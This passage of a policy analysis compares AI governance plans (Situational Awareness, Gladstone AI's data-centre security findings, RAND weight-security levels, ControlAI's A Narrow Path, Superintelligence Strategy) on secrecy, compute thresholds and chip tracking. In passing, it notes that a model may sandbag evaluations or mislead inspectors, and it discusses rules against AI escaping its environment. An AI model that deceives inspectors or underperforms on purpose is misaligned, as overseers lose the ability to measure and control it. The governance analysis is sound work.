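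He rejects a treaty before then because breaking it would be too easy and too rewarding. Arms control in the 1980s left each superpower with thousands of nuclear weapons, so a country that cheated by building a few hundred more would have gained little. If a few months' lead in AI brought decisive military power, a secret crash programme could overturn the balance before anyone responded.

*Situational Awareness* proposes a treaty once the United States has clearly won the race to superintelligence. China and others would promise not to build superintelligence and would accept restrictions on dangerous uses. In return, they would get a share of the peaceful benefits and a guarantee that the winners wouldn't interfere in their affairs. The proposal is modelled on Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that offered civilian nuclear technology to other countries, and on the nuclear Non-Proliferation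 Treaty with its inspectors. It sets no training limit and no end date. The treaty's enforcers would have superintelligence, so they could presumably keep up with falling compute requirements, which inspectors with a fixed cap could not do. Secrecy would therefore have to last only for the race and the first years after it, if the winners can control what they have built.

### Gladstone AI's investigation

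In *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the firm Gladstone AI examine what such a project would need in practice. They define superintelligence as AI significantly more capable than humans at all tasks, a somewhat higher bar than "nearly all cognitive tasks". Over twelve months they interviewed more than 100 people, including laboratory researchers, intelligence officers, data-centre builders and constitutional lawyers. In November 2024 they toured a large AI data centre with former special-forces soldiers and asked them how they would attack it. They named few of their sources and redacted many passages, so outsiders can't check the most alarming claims.

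The soldiers found a way to disable a $2 billion site for less than $30,000. The site's head of security estimated that repairs would take at least six months and possibly a year. Cheap additions to the building would stop the simplest versions of the attack. Harris and Harris also saw a demonstration in which hackers worked out the design of a small AI model from the power consumption of its hardware alone. They consider it plausible that some states can extract model weights through such leaked signals, but their evidence for this is blacked out.

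Supply chains were an equal concern. The baseboard management controller is a small chip that monitors a server's temperature and power, works even when the server is off, and has privileged access to the machine. One Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes about 70% of the world's supply. Most transformer substations contain Chinese parts that could serve as back doors for sabotage. According to a former intelligence official, only control of the whole chain, from the mine to final assembly, guarantees safety.

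A former OpenAI researcher described two security flaws that together would have let someone access the weights of the company's most valuable model and copy them out unnoticed. The researcher said managers knew about the flaws and left them open for months. A senior researcher at a leading laboratory said that well over half of frontier researchers were born abroad and that many were Chinese nationals. Harris and Harris report that Chinese security services put pressure on people through their relatives in China. They also acknowledge how much Chinese researchers have contributed to American AI, so strictly excluding them would deprive the laboratories of some of their best people.

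They conclude that one should assume the Chinese government already knows every algorithmic secret American laboratories have. If that was true in April 2025, any remaining American lead came from chips, talent or execution, and a lockdown could protect only later discoveries.

Their recommendations start at the design stage. Builders of new data centres should hire people who have carried out sabotage for governments, and intelligence agencies should help design the AI chips. They want the United States to make more of the critical components at home, including the packaging step that joins an AI chip to its memory, which is mostly done in Taiwan. The government should share intelligence about threats with laboratories and create a faster and more thorough clearance process. They would also replace export lists of forbidden buyers with lists of permitted ones, because Chinese firms have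 obtained controlled chips through shell companies.

Harris and Harris aim to make attacks difficult enough that the victim can tell who was responsible and threaten retaliation, though they don't expect to stop every attack. This goal is more modest than Aschenbrenner's, and it works better against sabotage than against theft, because retaliation can't make stolen information secret again.

### What "secure" would require

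The usual measure of security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the American research organisation RAND. It defines five security levels by the attacker each should stop. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study, reports under the same title that the study distinguishes 38 ways of attacking.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | People and time | Budget |
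|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional opportunists | One skilled person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agencies in routine operations | 100 specialists, a year | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states in top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years | Up to $1 billion |

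The most capable countries can mount Level 4 operations more than 100 times a year. Aschenbrenner's plan requires Level 5 security. A Level 4 system can "likely" stop most Level 4 attacks, but one could only "plausibly" claim that a Level 5 system would stop most Level 5 attacks.

One security expert told Harris and Harris that Level 4 would take at least 18 months to two years and a massive investment. A laboratory that started on the day their report appeared would have finished between October 2026 and April 2027 at the earliest. Level 5 would almost certainly need chips with new designs, and new data centres because builders can't add many of the protections to existing ones. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, an undated forum summary, puts most laboratories at Level 2 or 3 and estimates that reaching Level 5 would take up to five years of research and development.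 On that estimate, a programme begun in mid-2024 could take until 2029, two years after Aschenbrenner's date for AGI.

Algorithmic secrets are harder to guard than weights. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) adapted RAND's five security levels to these secrets with the help of 20 experts. Weights sit in one large file that a company can lock away, whereas a training method exists in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and a valuable one may take only a minute to explain. The experts judged that even the weakest attackers could use some routes, such as exposed passwords and former employees who talk. The main defence is to divide the work so that few people know a whole method.

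### Where the laboratories stood by 2026

In 2024 Google DeepMind, which Aschenbrenner thought might have the best security of any laboratory, rated itself at the lowest level of its own security scale. A year later Harris and Harris found that most American laboratories had improved somewhat but still could not resist a determined state. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, written about the same time, reaches the same conclusion and adds that security strong enough to keep out a state would slow safety research along with the laboratories' other work.

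RAND's July 2026 study provides more recent but indirect evidence. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that most frontier developers might already be taking the measures needed at the lower levels. They say companies could begin now on Level 3, which adds programmes against insider threats and formal rules for classifying information. Levels 4 and 5 would restrict travel, remote work and communication, and they say some of these measures may need government support and years of preparation. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which attempts to turn Level 5 into detailed requirements for data centres, reached only its first revision in 2026. A laboratory that wants to meet such a standard is therefore still near the beginning, even though Aschenbrenner's deadline for securing the secrets has passed.

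### How long a secret keeps a rival behind

Even if the laboratories stopped all theft, a rival could still discover the same methods, or somebody could publish them. If methods improve by a factor of r each year, a two-year lead in methods is equivalent to having r² times as much compute. At 3× a year, this is 9×, close to the low end of Aschenbrenner's 10× to 100×. At 10× a year, Epoch AI's guess for all training, a two-year lead requires a 100-fold advantage, and at Scher's 20× it requires a 400-fold advantage. Faster progress therefore shortens the lead that a given set of secrets provides.

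This calculation somewhat understates the value of secrecy. Researchers measured those rates in a period when followers could read many of the leaders' papers and download their models. A follower cut off from both would improve more slowly, so each secret would last longer. Chip controls could add to this delay, because a follower with few chips may be unable to tell which ideas work at large scale.

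Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some secrets give an advantage for only weeks and others for years, depending on how soon someone else finds them or finds something better. Outsiders can also infer some methods from a product's behaviour. They give reasoning models as an example. OpenAI released its first in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published its own, R1, in January 2025.

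DeepSeek is the best evidence against the plan. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that its V3 and R1 models competed with leading American systems on several benchmarks after training with about a tenth of the compute and budget. Harris and Harris attribute a more than tenfold gain in efficiency to three fairly simple techniques in V3, and say that American laboratories develop advantages of this kind internally. A Chinese company thus achieved a gain as large as the low end of the American advantage Aschenbrenner predicted, and then published the techniques behind it. The comparison with American systems makes DeepSeek look a little more efficient than it was, because its reported cost of $5.6 million covers only the final training run, and analysts put its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

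Aschenbrenner expected open-weight models to trail the frontier by a couple of years. By late 2026 the best of them were Chinese and only some months behind the strongest models on sale. Part of the reason is distillation, which tighter laboratory security can't prevent. A company that guards its own weights also can't stop a competitor from publishing comparable ones. Secrecy therefore delays terrorists, who can download an open-weight model, by months rather than years.

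He can fairly reply that laboratories published nearly everything until about 2022, so a narrow gap in the following years may reflect old papers and weak security rather than the natural speed of rediscovery. Comparing released models also leaves out the systems that laboratories keep to themselves, which are the ones that matter in his scenario. Anthropic's redactions from METR's assessment suggest that laboratories still have information worth hiding.

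Secrecy alone seems unlikely to preserve a two-year lead. Limits on computing power probably do more, because rediscovering a method doesn't give a rival more chips. Aschenbrenner considered algorithmic secrets much more important than export controls. On the evidence since 2024, export controls probably matter more, at least while China remains short of chips.

### Whether a race can be safe

A more basic objection is that the plan could fail even if no secrets leaked. *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*, an article in AI Frontiers, calls this problem the "Manhattan Trap". It argues that if superintelligence brings decisive military power, China has good reason to see an American project as a threat to its existence and to attack the project. The article also warns that a race makes loss of control more likely, and that the winner's concentrated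 power might damage the democracy it was meant to protect.

Aschenbrenner concedes that each side will have a strong incentive to disable the other's clusters before it falls irreversibly behind. He proposes opening negotiations once American victory is certain, so that China has something to gain by not attacking. But sabotage would be most attractive to China at that point, because it would know it was going to lose. His data centres would also need protection from attack as well as theft, and Hendrycks and colleagues think security against a superpower is implausible.

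*Against Aschenbrenner*, another forum essay, criticises him for hardly considering a pause and for being too pessimistic about international cooperation. Aschenbrenner argues against an early treaty because a signatory could cheat and finish a secret crash programme before the others noticed. Whether it could depends on how much computing power the programme would need and how well the others could monitor chips, and he estimates neither.

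## A Narrow Path: a phased plan for a twenty-year halt (2024)

*A Narrow Path*, released in October 2024, is a plan from ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against extinction risks from AI. Its lead author is Andrea Miotti, the group's executive director. ControlAI wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence, whereas Aschenbrenner would postpone any treaty until the United States had clearly won it. Phase 0 would stop everyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. Phase 1 would create international institutions to keep the halt from collapsing, and Phase 2 would use the time to develop powerful AI that people can control.

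### The 2023 compute cap and its exception

A year earlier, in *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) had proposed a simpler limit, a global cap on the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI system. They also proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would work under international oversight and be exempt from the cap.

They then put the cap into a draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. Governments would agree on an amount of compute and ban the development of any AI system that uses more. Wasil posted the text on a forum and asked for follow-up work to strengthen it and describe the compute limits in more detail.

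One reader objected to letting a supposedly more responsible group build what everyone else considers too dangerous. Exempting such a group from the cap does little harm if the danger comes from companies cutting corners to beat each other, because a single body without competitors can take its time. But the exemption defeats the cap's purpose if the danger is that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, since a careful group wouldn't know how either.

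An exempt consortium would also make the cap harder to maintain. Its researchers would discover better training methods, and any that leaked would reduce the compute everyone else needed to reach a given capability. MAGIC would therefore need the kind of security Aschenbrenner wants for American laboratories, even though its staff would come from many countries, some of them rivals.

### What Phase 0 prohibits

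Phase 0 starts from four safety conditions. A later brief for lawmakers, ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, turns them into prohibitions that apply to every model, however little compute went into it.

The first prohibition bans AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks. ControlAI calls such a system superintelligent, which is a lower threshold than "much better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks", so a model slightly beyond AGI would be illegal. The second forbids developing or deploying an AI system without a safety case, a robust argument for why the system won't use its dangerous capabilities. The third requires that an AI system be unable to leave its assigned environment, and lets the regulator forbid it to use outside networks even if its owner has authorised the access. The fourth forbids AI systems to improve or develop other AI systems.

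None of these prohibitions specifies an amount of compute, so better algorithms don't make them obsolete. They are hard to enforce, however, because a developer can't be sure what a model will be able to do until after training it, a problem Miotti discusses in the Future of Life Institute interview *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. The plan therefore adds licences based on quantities that a regulator can check in advance.

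### The three licences

| Licence | Who needs it | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers of large models | 10^25 FLOP | Present plans for reducing risks, including shutdown procedures |
| Compute | Cloud providers and data centres | 10^17 FLOP/s | Track hardware and verify customers' identity |
| Application | Developers who build on a licensed model | None | Keep modified models within the safety rules |

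The thresholds and duties in the table come from ControlAI's brief. Its training threshold matches the EU's, but developers above it would need permission to train. A regulator could license a run of any size, so the threshold is not a compute cap like the one in the 2023 treaty. Grok 4 used about 50 times the threshold. Under ControlAI's system, a company could train such a model only if the regulator judged its safety plans adequate.

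The compute licence would apply to small sites. At 16-bit precision, 101 H100s reach 10^17 FLOP/s. The brief doesn't specify a precision, and at 8 bits about 50 chips would be enough. The 101-chip cluster costs a few million dollars. By Sastry and colleagues' figures, it would draw roughly 130 kilowatts, excluding cooling, which is too little to stand out in satellite images or power contracts. The regulator would have to find such clusters mainly through sales records.

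The operator of a licensed site must keep track of its chips and carry out "know-your-customer" checks, a practice borrowed from banking. These checks make it harder to rent a large amount of computing power under a false name, but they don't affect someone who owns a smaller cluster and doesn't rent it out.

At first the two thresholds would work well together. A cluster just below the compute threshold, running at 50% utilisation, would take more than six years to perform 10^25 operations. Ten such clusters with fast enough links could do it in less than eight months. Training without a licence would still be illegal, but none of the clusters would need a compute licence if the regulator treated each as a separate site.

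The application licence is meant to catch dangerous changes to a model after its approval. The regulator would automatically approve an application that brought no significant gain in capability. The licence matters because post-training can make a finished model much more capable, but the regulator can enforce it only while the model stays on computers that a licensed company controls. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can modify it on their own computer without telling anyone.

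### Who can switch a system off

ControlAI's brief proposes an AI Safety Board that could order models and applications to be shut down. If a developer violated one of the four prohibitions, the regulator could withdraw its licences, delete its AI systems and pursue criminal charges.

In the forum discussion of *A Narrow Path*, a reader pointed out that shutting down a model costs its developer and its cloud provider money, so they might hesitate in an emergency. The reader suggested letting the regulator shut models down itself and letting companies sue for damages if it did so needlessly, but later concluded that the plan already intended something similar. Companies would carry out shutdowns until on-chip controls were widespread, after which the regulator could act directly. In its early years, the system would depend on the cooperation of the companies it regulates. On-chip controls,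 even if they worked, wouldn't reach copies of a model on older chips.

### What one country can enact alone

A single country can adopt most of Phase 0 by passing a law. It can set up the regulator, require licences and prohibit the four kinds of system on its own territory. Under ControlAI's US edition of *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, for example, Congress would turn the US AI Safety Institute into an independent agency, preferably outside the Department of Commerce. Commissioners nominated by the President and confirmed by the Senate would run it, and neither party could hold more than half the seats plus one. Fees from the regulated companies could pay for the agency, as drug companies' fees help pay for the Food and Drug Administration.

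The US edition is milder in places, leaving out the deletion of AI systems and the criminal charges. Its rule on safety cases also contains a drafting error. As written, the rule forbids a system "unless a robust safety case cannot be made", the reverse of what ControlAI intends.

An American law of this kind would bind OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and considerably slow the most advanced AI development, but it would not bind a Chinese company training a model in China. ControlAI wants to stop "anyone" from developing superintelligence, which requires every country with enough chips to adopt similar rules and believe that the others are enforcing them. Phase 0 therefore includes a treaty as well as national laws.

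### Institutions for a stable halt

Phase 1 is meant to protect the halt against "geopolitical rivalries or rogue development by state and non-state actors". ControlAI expects national laws and a first treaty to come under strain as governments change and the advantages of cheating grow, so it wants an international oversight system that can last.

One of the new bodies, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD), brings back the main feature of MAGIC. It would be a joint international project to build advanced AI while others are forbidden to. A reader on the forum compared it to a Manhattan Project with a ban on competitors. Another suggested that the industry might accept the plan more readily if GUARD could sell shares and access to its models, as AI companies do. But GUARD's investors would then have a reason to push for more capable models, and an international monopoly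 is supposed to remove that pressure.

The objection to MAGIC also applies to GUARD, but the order of the phases makes it less serious. *A Narrow Path* puts the prohibition first and leaves the attempt to build transformative AI to Phase 2, after researchers have worked out the scientific foundations. The safety of the exemption therefore depends on GUARD's willingness to wait for those foundations.

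### A science of intelligence

Phase 2 has the most distant goal, but part of it would be useful immediately. ControlAI wants a "science and metrology of intelligence", meaning reliable ways to measure intelligence and a theory of what makes a system intelligent. Engineers could then design AI systems to be safe from the start, instead of training them first and testing them afterwards.

A regulator enforcing Phase 0 would need such measurements from the first day. The law would forbid AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks, but there is no agreed test for that. Developers can tune models to do well on benchmarks, and a model may also deliberately do badly on them, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Preventing unsafe superintelligence*, David Wood (2024) considers the Phase 0 measures as good a starting point as any he has seen, but he warns that new capabilities can emerge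 unexpectedly and that an AI system might mislead its inspectors. He therefore wants work on the science and measurement of intelligence to begin urgently, without waiting until the halt is secure.

Wood would also include a way out in the agreement. If the science went badly, governments could move to a stricter pause on all new AI. If it went well, they could allow a single global body to proceed towards superintelligence.

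### Whether the controls could last twenty years

ControlAI claims that Phase 0, "with correct execution", should prevent superintelligence for the next 20 years. If correct execution means that the regulator finds every dangerous project in time, the claim is true almost by definition. But it is unclear whether a real regulator could do that for 20 years while the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling.

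The brief gives no rate for algorithmic progress and no schedule for lowering the thresholds. It makes the AI Safety Board "responsible for defining key regulatory thresholds", so the board could lower them whenever it saw the need. This is better than fixing the numbers in a treaty, because every signatory would have to renegotiate the treaty to change them. But a lower threshold brings more people under the law, and there could be too many sites to inspect.

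If the compute needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds each year and the board lowered both thresholds at the same rate, the compute licence would apply to anyone with two H100s after four years. After ten years, the training threshold would be about 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP, which one H100 could perform in two days at full speed. After twenty years, it would be 2.9 × 10^15 FLOP, which would take the same chip about three seconds.

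The last of these figures is absurd, which probably means the trend cannot continue for that long. Gundlach and colleagues' results also suggest that algorithms improve more slowly for small training runs. But even at a rate of only 1.7× a year, twenty years would bring the training threshold down to about three days of computing on one H100, and the regulator would be licensing the owners of individual computers.

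The board could lower the thresholds more slowly if superintelligence needed far more than 10^25 FLOP. This seems likely at present, since several companies have exceeded that number without producing superintelligence. That gives the regulator some years in which a slightly outdated threshold would do no harm, though nobody knows how many. ControlAI's prohibition on anything smarter than a human also applies well before superintelligence in the stronger sense.

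Soon after *A Narrow Path* appeared, a reader who had written a rival plan said its main weakness was that monitoring large data centres doesn't easily stop algorithmic progress. A threshold of about 100 chips partly answers this, because it covers much more than large data centres, but it wouldn't stop a researcher from finding a better method on a handful of chips and publishing it. ControlAI's brief restricts AI systems that do AI research but, unlike the MIRI draft, places no limit on research by people.

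Wood addresses a broader version of the objection, that better hardware and software will eventually let so many people build superintelligence that no pause can last. He gives three reasons a pause could last longer than critics expect. Specialised AI could help inspectors, and monitoring might improve as fast as training does. People who understood the danger might lose interest in building superintelligence and become more willing to report those who tried. People might also have less reason to want superintelligence if safer, more limited AI were already making them prosperous.

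The first reason is the most convincing, at least for large projects that leave traces in chip sales, electricity use or network traffic. It is weaker for small clusters, which leave few traces. The other two depend on nearly everyone changing their mind. A halt would fail if even one capable group with enough compute remained unpersuaded, and more groups have enough compute every year because the amount required is falling.

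Twenty years therefore seems much too long to expect fixed thresholds to work, and optimistic even if the board keeps lowering them. The plan could still delay superintelligence by several years. Phases 1 and 2 might extend the halt by producing better inspections, or might produce a safe way to end it early, but ControlAI assigns the twenty years to Phase 0 alone.

### The ban on AI that improves AI

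One provision of Phase 0 could slow the decline itself. According to the brief, "AI systems should not improve or develop other AI systems". The original policy's heading is narrower and refers to improvement "at machine speed".

A forum reader argued that the ban wasn't worth including in *A Narrow Path* because it adds little protection beyond the other three conditions, and governments would find it either too unpopular to pass or too weak to be useful. A co-author replied that the policy covers only "found systems", ControlAI's term for AI that a computer finds through mathematical optimisation rather than software that people write, so most ordinary programs would be unaffected. The reader asked whether this definition would still cover nearly all useful AI, since developers find the weights of systems such as ChatGPT by optimisation.

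Both sides have a point. Found systems are a small part of the world's software, but they include every language model a laboratory might use in its research. The ban would also slow research more now than it would have in 2024. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for most of the current acceleration at Anthropic, and a strict version of the ban would outlaw much of that assistance. Read literally, the brief might also prohibit distillation and the use of AI to generate training data, both now common.

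The same evidence makes the ban more important for a long halt. If AI assistance doubles the pace of progress, the board has to lower its thresholds much faster, and a plan without the ban would run out of time sooner. A narrower ban would burden companies less but gain less time. Even the strict version would only slow progress to the pace of human researchers, about 3× a year.

Enforcement would be difficult. An engineer with a laptop can ask a coding assistant for help with a training method. An inspector would need access to the laboratory's internal records to detect this, and a small team outside the licensing system might not keep such records.

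### Incentives to join, and China

In June 2025 Apart Research, a group that organises short research contests, invited participants to red-team the plan, or look for weaknesses in it. Longterm Wiki's *Red Teaming A Narrow Path* reproduces the summary of one entry, by Gideon Daniel Giftson T, who reviewed all six Phase 0 policies. He found vague definitions, technically unsound rules about capabilities, an unfair licensing system and no preparation for rare disasters. He also thought states needed stronger incentives to sign the treaty, and the contest's reviewer agreed.

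Giftson proposed overseeing chips from the moment of manufacture and stopping the development of general AI systems until researchers had better tools for analysing them. He conceded that even these changes wouldn't guarantee 20 years without superintelligence, though they might leave the world better prepared for it. His entry was a short contest submission, but its point about incentives is hard to dismiss. Countries far behind in AI would give up little by signing, while the United States and China would give up the most, and the halt cannot work without them. Wood suggests guaranteeing a share of the benefits of safer AI to countries that abandon their own ambitions, though this is worth less to a country that already has a strong AI industry.

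*Local detours on a narrow path*, another essay from the red-teaming, focuses on China. ControlAI wants each country's regulator to have "adequate independence from political decision-making" because the regulator would judge safety cases, enforce the prohibitions, and have the power to shut down training runs or whole projects. The essay identifies four assumptions behind the plan and argues that they don't match how a one-party state works.

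The regulator's independence is a clear example, because the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates chatbots, is also an office of the Communist Party. It can stop a private company, perhaps faster than an American agency could, because it has less reason to fear a lawsuit. But it could hardly stop a project that the Party's leaders had ordered. An American regulator might also struggle to stop a secret military project that the President wanted. A treaty between the two countries would therefore need inspectors or monitoring equipment that both sides could trust without trusting each other's regulators. *Local detours* criticizes this design, but it doesn't show that China would reject every agreement.

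### From a treaty plan to national campaigns

Since 2024, ControlAI has put more of its effort into persuading individual legislatures. Its *Designing the DIP* presents the newer Direct Institutional Plan as an application of the principles in *A Narrow Path*. Under this plan, supporters ask their own elected representatives to pass the measures, one country at a time. *The Direct Institutional Plan* reports that the group has written policy briefs for particular countries and draft bills for Britain and the United States. ControlAI also cited *A Narrow Path* in its *2025 AI Action Plan Comments*, a submission to the US government.

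This approach lets countries act before a treaty is negotiated. ControlAI's *How to Help* cites a British campaign as proof that contacting politicians directly works. But winning politicians' support is still far from passing a law, and the countries that act first would restrict their own companies while others carried on. This would bring the incentive problem from the red-teaming into national politics, where a company could argue that the law only helps its foreign competitors.

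ControlAI has also distanced itself from a cruder limit on compute, a ban on building new data centres in the United States. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour oppose such a ban because it doesn't directly address the risks and would still allow somebody to build dangerous AI. They want governments to prohibit superintelligence itself. Their argument is stronger because companies already own enough chips for training runs far above ControlAI's threshold. A prohibition on superintelligence would have to cover those chips too, and a regulator would need to know what their owners were training to enforce it.

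## Superintelligence Strategy: deterrence between states and denial to rogue actors (2025)

A ban on superintelligence of the kind ControlAI wants would need inspectors that every major power trusted. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* for governments that trust each other less. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. The expert version of the paper, from March 2025, treats superpowers and terrorists as separate problems. Rivals can restrain a superpower with threats because it has data centres, cities and a government to lose. Terrorist groups have much less to lose and are harder to find, so the paper proposes keeping dangerous AI out of their hands altogether.

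### Sabotage between superpowers

*Superintelligence Strategy* calls the threat of sabotage between states Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The paper argues that a state with sole control of a superintelligence might develop weapons that defeat its rivals' nuclear forces, and that a state that lost control of one would endanger everyone. Other states would have good reason to sabotage the project in either case, and the expectation of sabotage should deter governments from pursuing it.

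Sabotage could start with covert interference in a training run and escalate to open cyberattacks, then missile strikes on data centres, then attacks on targets unrelated to AI. The paper's clearest example of a project worth attacking is an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems does AI research without human researchers.

The threat is credible only while rivals can find and damage the project. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that they currently can, because frontier AI is developed in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. To keep the standoff stable, *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that states agree on the steps of escalation, build AI data centres far from cities and let each other inspect them. Aschenbrenner, who expects a race, wants the data centres fortified.

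*Superintelligence Strategy* sets no training cap. It judges a moratorium unstable, since either side could break it and neither could reliably check on the other. Under its plan, a company may train a model of any size as long as no rival state finds the project alarming enough to attack. Like ControlAI's prohibitions, the red line doesn't depend on a FLOP threshold. Better algorithms still make a threatening project harder to spot, because they reduce the compute it needs and rivals would look for it mainly at large data centres.

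### Treating chips like fissile material

The paper proposes "compute security" against terrorists and rogue states. Governments would know where every high-end AI chip is and keep smugglers from moving chips to rogue actors, much as they try to do with fissile material and the ingredients of chemical weapons. The proposals combine chip tracking with chip security.

| Measure | How it would work |
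|---|---|
| Licences with records | The seller names each chip's recipient, and the record follows the chip through any resale |
| End-use visits | Officials go to the declared site and check that the chips are there |
| Tamper-evident cameras | Cameras watch the chips day and night and show whether anyone has interfered with them |
| Verified decommissioning | Officials confirm that obsolete or broken chips are really out of use |
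| Geolocation | The chip reports where it is |
| Periodic licensing | The chip needs renewed permission to keep working |
| Networking limits | The chip connects only to approved chips |
| Training or inference modes | The chip is set either to train models or to run finished ones |

The list is long because smugglers have several ways to evade controls. A shell company can appear in sales records as a legitimate buyer, so an official has to visit the building. The owner could ship the chips abroad after the visit, so cameras have to monitor them between inspections. The owner could also report some chips as burnt out and secretly sell them, which only verified decommissioning would expose. These four measures need inspectors and money but no new technology. The other four depend on features of the chip itself. Hendrycks and colleagues think manufacturers could add some of these features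 through firmware updates without redesigning the chip, though it is uncertain how well they would withstand a determined owner.

Superpowers could agree to much of this while remaining rivals. The United States wants Russia to keep track of Russian fissile material, and Hendrycks argues that it should want other powers to keep track of their chips for the same reason. None of them gains if a terrorist group gets hold of a cluster. The argument is persuasive when the purpose is to deny chips to terrorists, but weaker when Washington would learn from the same records how much computing power the Chinese army has. The paper mostly leaves aside the harder task of denying chips to a powerful state.

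The paper also urges the United States to build more chip factories at home to protect its supply from a crisis over Taiwan. Inspectors would then have more factories to monitor.

### Guarding weights and screening requests

Superintelligence Strategy also proposes protecting model weights. Hendrycks recommends security against terrorists and disloyal employees, roughly Levels 3 and 4 on RAND's five-level scale. He considers Level 5, the standard for keeping out superpowers, daunting and much less important. His practical reasons include researchers' family ties abroad, the difficulty of getting security clearances and the harm to American competitiveness.

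The lower standard also suits MAIM, since a rival that can see into a project, or even copy its model, has less reason to bomb it. But it leaves a gap in the plan to keep AI from rogue actors. If Chinese spies copy an American model, the security of its weights then depends on whichever country guards them less carefully. China would have its own reasons to keep the copy from terrorists, but American inspectors could not confirm that it had done so.

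Safeguards on deployed models form the last layer. Companies would train their models to refuse dangerous requests and would watch for customers who make them, much as DNA synthesis firms check orders against known pathogens. These measures fail once a capable model runs on local hardware, and the Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* makes this point about DeepSeek's models. An open-weight release therefore removes both the protection of the weights and most of the safeguards, leaving the chips as the only barrier.

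### Only the standoff has an end date

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the standoff between superpowers as "not meant to persist for decades". Hendrycks and Khoja later wrote that MAIM should hold off a destabilising project "for some years", until states can move to a system they can verify. The nonproliferation half of the plan has no such time limit. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, takes it to mean indefinitely preventing the spread of models that could be misused. That reading seems fair, because a group that can make a pandemic virus with the help of AI will be about as dangerous in 2045 as in 2027, unless the world has better defences by then.

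These time horizons are the wrong way round for a policy based on chips. Denying a capability to terrorists is supposed to last indefinitely, but the compute needed for that capability falls every year, which undermines this half of the plan first. Restraining superpowers means watching the largest projects in the world, which will need large numbers of chips for as long as anyone does.

"Superintelligence Strategy" bases its argument on the close link between compute and capability. That link is strong at any one time, but it is a much weaker guide to how many chips a particular capability will need five years later. The paper mentions a future with lower compute needs only where it discusses AI-assisted inspection, in which an AI system would examine a project's code and report a single yes or no on whether the project complied. Inspectors could then check smaller projects without learning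 their secrets. This would be useful between governments that have agreed to inspections, but not against a group whose project nobody has found.

### Eight chips in a basement

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner writes that export controls are useless for stopping somebody from stacking eight GPUs, the processors used for AI, in a basement. We can estimate when eight GPUs would be enough to train a dangerous model. Eight H100s running for a year at 50% utilisation would perform about 1.25 × 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP). If a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with as much compute as Grok 4, about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, that is a 4,000th of what is needed. If the requirement then falls 3× a year, eight H100s would be enough after 7.5 years. At 10× a year it would take 3.6 years, and at 20× it would take 2.8. The training run would add another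 year.

The real time could be longer, since Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that small training runs benefit less from better algorithms. It could also be much shorter, because a terrorist group has little reason to train a model from scratch when it can steal or download one. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that a single cluster of a few GPUs can run a frontier model. The weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which just about fits in the memory of 13 H100s, at 80 gigabytes each.

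Thirteen missing chips are much harder to notice in a registry of millions than in a registry of thousands. If OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 had consisted of 1.7 million actual H100s, a registry that accounted for 99.99% of them would still have missed 170, enough for 13 copies of the model.

Some of the paper's measures don't help at this scale. A limit on networking keeps stray chips from forming a large cluster, but a terrorist group doesn't need one. A chip locked to inference can't train a model, but it can still run a stolen one. Geolocation and periodic licensing would still help, because they act on each chip separately, if the group's chips have these features and the group can't disable them. Verified decommissioning becomes more valuable over time, as the chips that data centres discard become good enough to be dangerous.

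Compute security would still limit how much a group could do with a model. Someone with 13 chips might get advice on a pathogen from one copy, but an automated hacking campaign or a serious AI research effort could require thousands of copies. Compute security would also hold back a rogue state that wanted a large cluster of its own. These benefits are real but fall well short of denying rogue actors the capability.

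Barnett would prevent the training of dangerous models, including those that could automate AI research or that somebody could modify to cause catastrophic harm. He argues that once such a model exists, its owner can't prove to other states that every copy is gone, and governments that want to contain it have to monitor even small clusters. *Superintelligence Strategy* would let responsible companies train models with dangerous uses and rely on its three layers to contain them afterwards. Without a cap, the number of models that need containing grows every year.

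### Time to adapt

Toner accepts that AI could soon help terrorists cause mass casualties and that enough people would try, but she disagrees about the remedy. She distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier, the best models at any given time, from policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as helping a novice engineer smallpox. The rising cost of reaching the frontier makes frontier projects easier to watch, but the access effect puts a fixed capability within more people's reach every year. Toner thinks a task that needed a world-class cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

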